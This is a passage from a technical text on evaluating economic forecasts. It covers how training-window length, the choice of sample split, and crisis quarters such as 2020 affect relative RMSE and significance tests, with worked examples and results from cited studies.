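With a 40-quarter window, forecasts are scored on all three decades, and the relative RMSE is $\sqrt{17/17} = 1.00$. With an 80-quarter window, they are scored on the last two decades, and it is $\sqrt{14/13} = 1.04$. With a 120-quarter window, they are scored on only the last decade, and it is $\sqrt{6/5} = 1.10$. These results differ only because the scored quarters differ, since all three windows give 1.10 when scored on 2015 to 2024. A table of the original results would wrongly suggest that short windows suit the model better.

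With an expanding window, $R$ affects only which forecasts are scored, because the forecast for 2015Q1 is the same whether scoring began in 1995 or 2005. A study that reports "robustness to $R$" under an expanding scheme has therefore tested only sensitivity to the sample split. To test the effect of the amount of training data, the researcher has to change the date on which the training data begin.

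The term "forecast window" is easy to confuse with the training window. Rogoff and Stavrakeva use it to mean the scored part of the sample, so a sample of 120 quarters with a first training window of 30 has a forecast window of 90. Their finding that exchange-rate models are not robust to the forecast window is therefore about the scored quarters.

In a 2013 survey, Rossi varied both the training window and the evaluation period to separate their effects. Money supplies and output helped predict the German exchange rate only with short training windows, and only in the late 1980s. They helped predict the Japanese rate only with long windows, and only in the late 2000s. Comparing window lengths over one fixed period would have missed at least one of these results.

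### Rolling against expanding on the same months

*Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti, November 2026) compares rolling and expanding windows on the same scored months. They test BAR, a penalised regression that sets small coefficients to exactly zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged. They forecast US consumer price inflation using 126 monthly series, less five with many missing values, from January 1960 to December 2025, and use a first-order autoregression as the benchmark. The rolling-window results are in the main text and the expanding-window results are in an appendix. The next table gives BAR's relative RMSE.

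| Scored months | Window | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2019 | Rolling | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| 1990–2019 | Expanding | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| 2020–2021 | Rolling | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| 2020–2021 | Expanding | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| 2022–2025 | Rolling | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| 2022–2025 | Expanding | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

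Cubadda and colleagues say that the two schemes lead to identical conclusions for the years before the pandemic, which is true of their main result but not of the forecasts twelve months ahead. One month ahead, BAR was the most accurate of the five penalised regressions under both schemes, with a gain of 13 or 14 percent. Twelve months ahead, BAR was 2 percent worse than the autoregression with rolling windows and 37 percent worse with an expanding one. The other four regressions stayed within 1 percent of the autoregression under both schemes.

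The twelve-month result probably reflects a few very large errors, because BAR's mean absolute error relative to the benchmark's rose only from 1.02 to 1.07. With 360 scored months, a single error about 17 times the benchmark's RMSE would raise the relative RMSE from 1.02 to 1.37. A researcher who finds such a jump should look at the individual errors before drawing conclusions about the window.

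In 2020 and 2021, whether BAR beat the benchmark depended on the scheme, both one month ahead (1.10 or 0.90) and six months ahead (1.21 or 0.93). The period covers only 24 months, many of them unusual, so these results are weak evidence about the model.

The agreement before the pandemic is also weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the rolling and expanding schemes used much the same data. The rolling window was 360 months long for forecasts up to 2000 and 492 months long from 2001, so in both January 1990 and January 2001 it started in January 1960 and was identical to the expanding window. At the end of 2019 it reached back to late 1978. Because both windows were long, the comparison leaves open how BAR would do with ten or fifteen years of data.

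Relative RMSE also does not show whether a difference comes from the model or the benchmark. For one-month-ahead forecasts in 2020 and 2021, the relative RMSE of the Lasso, a standard penalised regression, was 0.84 with rolling windows and 0.76 with an expanding window. Either the Lasso's forecasts were better with the expanding window or those of the benchmark autoregression were worse, and a reader cannot tell which without the autoregression's RMSE in percentage points.

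### Making a sensitivity table

A table or plot of the results at several windows costs little for most models. The following procedure avoids the problems above.

1. Choose the scored quarters first and keep them the same for every window. The longest window has to fit before the first scored quarter.
2. Write down the window lengths before looking at any results. For quarterly data, 40, 60, 80 and 120 quarters plus an expanding window cover most of the useful range. Name one of them as the main specification.
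3. Tune the model afresh at each length, and give every length the same number of runs.
4. Estimate the benchmark at each length too, and report its RMSE in the units of the forecast. Add one benchmark that does not depend on the window, such as the no-change forecast, so that a weak benchmark cannot pass for a strong model.
5. Report the relative RMSE at every length, for each horizon separately.
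6. Add a row in which the researcher chooses the window at each forecast origin from earlier data only.

Keeping the scored quarters fixed leaves fewer quarters to score. With 200 quarters of data and a longest window of 120, only 80 remain. A researcher who needs more can drop the longest window, or add a second panel that scores each window on every quarter available to it. The second panel should give the number of scored quarters for each row, because its rows are not comparable with one another.

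The row in step 6 is the only one a forecaster could have followed without knowing the outcome. In simulations, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) chose the window this way for models whose predictors are factors. When the relationships broke or drifted, this lowered the relative RMSE against full-sample estimation by at least 0.28. The study also lists the window lengths it selected. If these vary widely from one origin to the next, the data contain little information about the best window.

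For a regression, a plot of the relative RMSE against every window length is more informative than a table. Rolling windows of 60 and 61 quarters share almost all their data, so the curve should be smooth. An isolated dip at one length is probably due to luck or to one unusual quarter entering or leaving the training data. A curve that rises steadily with the window length suggests that old data make the forecasts worse, while a steady fall suggests that the short windows contain too little data for the model. If the curve crosses 1 within the range, whether the model beats the benchmark depends on the window length, and the study should report the lengths at which it does.

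Rossi and Inoue's critical values for significance tests assume that the number of scored quarters shrinks as the window grows, so they do not apply to a table with fixed scored quarters. For nested linear models, Clark and McCracken's simulation method can supply critical values instead. The researcher runs the loop on each artificial series at every window in the table, then compares the largest statistic across windows in the actual data with the largest from each artificial series. With five windows and 1,000 artificial series, this takes 5,000 runs of the loop.

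## How the choice of scored quarters changes the result

Fixing the scored quarters in advance makes results for different window lengths comparable, but the researcher still has to choose those quarters. An expanding window requires the same choice, because its average error also depends on where scoring starts.

Researchers differ in which quarters they score. Marcellino and colleagues used the first 20 years of data for estimation and scored the rest. Others score the last 10 or 20 years, and a textbook by Stock and Watson advises starting at a date near the end of the sample.

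### Searching for a sample split

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, measured how often a researcher who tries many splits finds skill that does not exist. They compared nested linear models estimated on an expanding window and simulated 10,000 cases in which the extra predictors were useless. In each case, they ran the usual nested-model test at every split between 10 and 90 percent of the sample. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one split produced a significant result.

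| Extra predictors | Test at 1 percent level | Test at 5 percent level | Test at 10 percent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 14.8 | 25.8 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 17.2 | 31.2 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 22.0 | 38.0 |

If many researchers study the same series, each with a different start date, and mostly publish significant results, the effect is the same as if one researcher had tried all those start dates and reported mostly the significant results.

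When the predictors are useless, the smallest p-value most often comes from a late split, between 80 and 90 percent of the way through the sample. Even searching only that range produces a false finding more than 10 percent of the time. Useful predictors are easiest to detect at early splits. If $r$ is the share of the sample before the split, the strength of the signal in the test is proportional to $\sqrt{1-r}$, which is 0.95 for a split at 10 percent of the sample, 0.71 at half and 0.32 at 90 percent. A result that is significant only for the last few years therefore deserves the most suspicion.

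This argument for early splits assumes that the relationship is stable. An early split also leaves too little data to estimate a model with many coefficients for the first forecasts.

### The minimum p-value

To correct for the search, Hansen and Timmermann run it openly:

1. Run the expanding loop once, starting at 10 percent of the sample, and store all the forecast errors.
2. For each split up to 90 percent, compute the test statistic from the errors after that split.
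3. Convert each statistic to a p-value using the distribution for that split.
4. Take the smallest p-value and compare it with a stricter cut-off.

Step 3 is necessary because the distribution of the statistic changes with the split, so picking the largest raw statistic would arbitrarily favour some splits. The procedure needs no extra estimation, because the forecasts for the earliest split include those for all later ones, but searching over window lengths requires running the estimation loop again for each length.

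With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value across all splits has to be below 1.3 percent for significance at the 5 percent level, and below 2.9 percent at the 10 percent level. For three or more predictors, the published table gives a 5 percent cut-off of 0.1 percent, which is almost certainly a misprint. In the same article, an ordinary 1 percent test applied to every split rejects at least once about 5.5 percent of the time with three predictors, so the cut-off should be just under 1 percent.

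They applied the test to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010, with the average past return as the benchmark. One model used the default spread, the gap between the yields on riskier and safer corporate bonds. It looked useful only if scoring started between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. Its smallest p-value was 3.4 percent, which is not significant even at the 10 percent level after the correction. A model using the dividend yield passed the corrected test, with a smallest p-value below 0.1 percent.

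One study added four factors, extracted from 131 series, to an autoregression for monthly US inflation from 1960 to 2007. The p-values were close to 1 for the earliest splits and fell sharply once scoring started after the Federal Reserve's change of policy in 1979. A researcher who started scoring in the early 1980s could have concluded that the factors help. The study gives the smallest p-value as 2.3 percent in one place and 1.8 percent in another, but neither is significant at the 5 percent level after the correction.

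The dividend yield result may be weaker than it looks. Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, argue that tabulated critical values fail for predictors like the dividend yield, which change very slowly and whose unexpected changes are correlated with returns. In their simulations with 1,200 months of data, Rossi and Inoue's tests at the 5 percent level rejected a true null hypothesis 9.8 percent of the time with the average statistic and 13.3 percent with the largest. They expect the same problem with Hansen and Timmermann's test, and recommend simulating critical values from data that behave like the actual predictor.

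Kolev and Karapandza plotted the p-value at every split date for each of 21 predictors of stock returns. For many predictors, the conclusion changed with the date. Their joint test, which allows for the search over both splits and predictors, still rejected the hypothesis that none of the 21 had any predictive value.

### Adding one pandemic quarter to forty ordinary ones

Even after a researcher settles on a start date, the result can depend on one or two quarters, because squaring gives large errors so much weight. Suppose that over 40 ordinary quarters a benchmark has an RMSE of 2 percentage points and a model has an RMSE of 1.8, for a relative RMSE of 0.90. The squared errors add up to 160 for the benchmark and 129.6 for the model.

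If the sample also includes a quarter like the second quarter of 2020, in which the benchmark misses by 30 points and the model by 33, that quarter adds squared errors of 900 and 1,089. The totals rise to 1,060 and 1,218.6, and the relative RMSE becomes 1.07. Even if the model had forecast all 40 ordinary quarters perfectly, it would still be less accurate than the benchmark, with a relative RMSE of 1.01.

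The next table adds the ratio of mean absolute errors, assuming this ratio was also 0.90 in ordinary times and the benchmark's mean absolute error was 1.6 points. The last column gives the Diebold-Mariano statistic, calculated with a standard deviation of 2 for the loss differences in ordinary quarters. Positive values favour the model.

| Scored quarters | Relative RMSE | Relative mean absolute error | Diebold-Mariano statistic |
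|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ordinary quarters | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| Plus one crisis quarter, model misses by 33 | 1.07 | 0.96 | −0.83 |
| Plus one crisis quarter, model misses by 25 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.11 |

In the last row, the model does much better than the benchmark in the crisis, but its lead is no longer statistically significant because the extreme quarter raises the standard error as much as it raises the average loss difference. If the loss difference is $D$ in one quarter and zero in the other $n-1$, the average is $D/n$ and the standard deviation is $D/\sqrt{n}$. The standard error is then also $D/n$, so the statistic is exactly 1, however large $D$ is.

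In *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024) prove a general version of this result and show it in real data. They compared the SPF's median forecast of current-quarter nominal GDP with a forecast of no growth, which is a very weak benchmark. From 2000 to 2019, the survey's RMSE was 0.22 times the benchmark's, and the test statistic was −7.27 (negative values favour the survey). When they added the first three quarters of 2020, the ratio improved to 0.16, but the statistic shrank to −1.92, which is smaller in absolute value than the critical value of 2.03.

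One suggestion is to test a crisis separately when its dates are known. The researcher checks whether the loss difference in those quarters is further from its average than nearly all the differences in ordinary quarters. In simulations with a single very large shock, this check detected the change 67 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the Diebold-Mariano test. The check can show that relative accuracy changed during the crisis, but not which forecaster is better overall.

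A crisis quarter that is excluded from the score can still distort later forecasts if it stays in the training window. For example, growth might follow a first-order autoregression with a slope of 0.3, except that it falls 32 points below its average in one quarter and rises 32 points above it in the next. If the training data also include 40 ordinary quarters, each with a variance of 4, those two quarters change the estimated slope to about −0.44. With 200 ordinary quarters, the estimate is about −0.28. Leaving the crisis out of the estimation, or giving large residuals less weight, as robust estimation methods do, keeps the slope near 0.3. Otherwise, under a rolling window, the distortion lasts until the crisis drops out, which takes ten years with a 40-quarter window.

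### How recent studies treat 2020

Studies from 2026 handle the pandemic in different ways. *MACROCAST* leaves out forecasts for January to June 2020. Montes-Galdón's inflation forecasts start in December 2020, so the collapse appears only in his training data. Cubadda and colleagues score 2020 and 2021 as a separate period and report both squared and absolute errors. The next table gives their one-month-ahead results for US inflation with rolling windows, relative to a first-order autoregression. The adaptive Lasso and SCAD are variants of the Lasso that shrink large coefficients less.

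| Method | RMSE, 1990–2019 | RMSE, 2020–2021 | Mean absolute error, 2020–2021 | RMSE, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | 0.86 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Adaptive Lasso, ridge start | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Adaptive Lasso, Lasso start | 0.91 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Lasso | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| SCAD | 0.92 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The best method differs in each period. The Lasso was the worst of the five methods before the pandemic and the best during it. In 2020 and 2021, four of the five did worse than the autoregression on squared errors, but all five did better on absolute errors, so the four methods' worse squared-error results come from a few large misses.

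### Plots of cumulative errors

A plot of the cumulative difference in squared errors makes such episodes visible. For each scored quarter $t$ the researcher plots

$$C_t = \sum_{s \le t}\left(e_{\text{benchmark},s}^2 - e_{\text{model},s}^2\right)$$

The line rises when the model is more accurate than the benchmark and falls when it is less accurate. In the example above, it rises by 0.76 a quarter to about 30, then drops by 189 in one quarter. This pattern describes the model's performance much better than a relative RMSE of 1.07 does.

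The plot also covers every start date. To see the result for scoring from 1965, the reader draws a new zero line at the curve's height just before that year. If the curve ends above the new line, the model was more accurate from 1965 on.

In *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Welch and Goyal (2007) made these plots for the main published predictors of the equity premium (the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate). The benchmark forecast was the average past premium, and the data were annual, some going back to 1872. Changing the date when scoring started could reverse a conclusion. The RMSE of a model based on the ratio of earnings to share prices was 0.08 percentage points larger than the benchmark's when scoring started 20 years after the data began, but 0.11 points smaller when it started in 1965.

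For many predictors, the gains over the average past premium came largely from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. The dividend-price ratio did best between 1937 and 1984, and more than half of its gain came from the oil shock. Only one predictor, the share of equity in all new share and bond issues, had a statistically significant gain in the annual forecasts, and its significance also depended on the oil shock. Over the last 30 years of the sample, it forecast worse than the average past premium.

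Welch and Goyal would trust a model only if it fits significantly in-sample and its line generally drifts upward, including in recent decades and not just in one short or unusual period. These conditions are sensible but informal, and a line can drift upward for years by luck. A follow-up paper, *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024), examined 29 newer predictors from 26 articles. More than a third were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out-of-sample.

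Cubadda and colleagues plot the same sums with the sign reversed. At the one-month horizon, BAR's improvement over the autoregression came mainly between 2000 and 2010. BAR did much worse than the autoregression in 2009 at the twelve-month horizon and during the pandemic at the six-month horizon, although it did better one month ahead in both episodes.

### The fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed a formal test for whether one forecaster was better at some point in the evaluation sample, even if the two were equally accurate on average. The steps are:

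1. Compute the loss difference $d_t$ for each of the $P$ scored quarters.
2. Choose a stretch of $m$ quarters, for example 30 percent of $P$.
3. For every run of $m$ consecutive quarters, compute the sum of the loss differences divided by $\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}$. Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the loss differences over the whole evaluation sample, adjusted for correlation between quarters.
4. Take the largest absolute value. With $m$ at 30 percent of $P$, it has to exceed 3.01 for significance at the 5 percent level.

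Suppose a model's loss difference averages +2 over 40 quarters and −2 over the next 40, with serially uncorrelated noise of standard deviation 2. The average over all 80 quarters is zero, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic is also zero. But a stretch of 24 quarters within either half, scaled by the full-sample standard deviation of 2.83, gives a statistic of about $2\sqrt{24}/2.83 = 3.5$ in absolute value, which is significant.

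In Giacomini and Rossi's simulations, the test had the wrong rate of false rejections when $m$ was 10 percent of the sample, and it lost power when $m$ was large and relative accuracy changed. The test also uses the standard deviation of the whole sample, so a pandemic quarter weakens it, as it does the Diebold-Mariano test. In the SPF comparison, the statistic favoured the survey in every stretch of 2000 to 2019, ranging from −5.83 to −2.04. With three quarters of 2020 added, it ranged from −2.49 to −0.21 and was not significant in any stretch.

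*Forecasting with Economic News* (2022) used the test to find when measures of news sentiment improve forecasts. With stretches of 8 quarters for GDP and 24 months for monthly series, sentiment helped significantly in some periods but not throughout. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) compares the test with a newer method that searches jointly over stretches of unknown length and forecast horizons, so the researcher does not have to choose $m$ in advance.

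In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2021) shows that breaks in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecasting performance, so testing for such breaks does not establish whether performance changed. She recommends testing the forecasts directly.

### Whether to drop crisis quarters

Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving short, extreme episodes out of the main comparison. No model estimated on data through 2019 could have predicted a pandemic, so its error in the second quarter of 2020 is weak evidence of its quality. Including that quarter can also hide a difference in accuracy that is clear in 80 other quarters.

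The main objection to leaving crises out of the scoring is that forecasts matter most in a crisis. A central bank loses little from an error of half a point in a calm year but a great deal from missing a deep recession. Dropping crises also favours models that do badly in them. The advantage of Fen and Undavia's neural network came mainly from recessions, so scoring only calm years removed the main reason to use it. Rossi reports that Ng and Wright found that the predictors that would have helped in the crisis of 2007 to 2009 differed from those that helped in normal times, so results from one kind of quarter can't be assumed to hold in the other.

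It is also unclear which quarters to drop. Few researchers would object to dropping the second quarter of 2020, but the fourth quarter of 2008 was part of a financial recession of the kind that forecasters are supposed to anticipate. A researcher who chooses after seeing the forecast errors can drop whichever quarters hurt the model's score.

It is better to report the result with and without the crisis, and to list the individual errors for the crisis quarters, since an average over two or three of them is not very informative. Researchers should state the exclusion rule before the results and specify which target quarters and forecast origins it covers. If a researcher drops only the targets from 2020, a four-quarter-ahead forecast made in the second quarter of 2020 for the second quarter of 2021 is still scored. That forecast starts from the most extreme data in the sample, and its error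 can be nearly as large as the ones the researcher removed.
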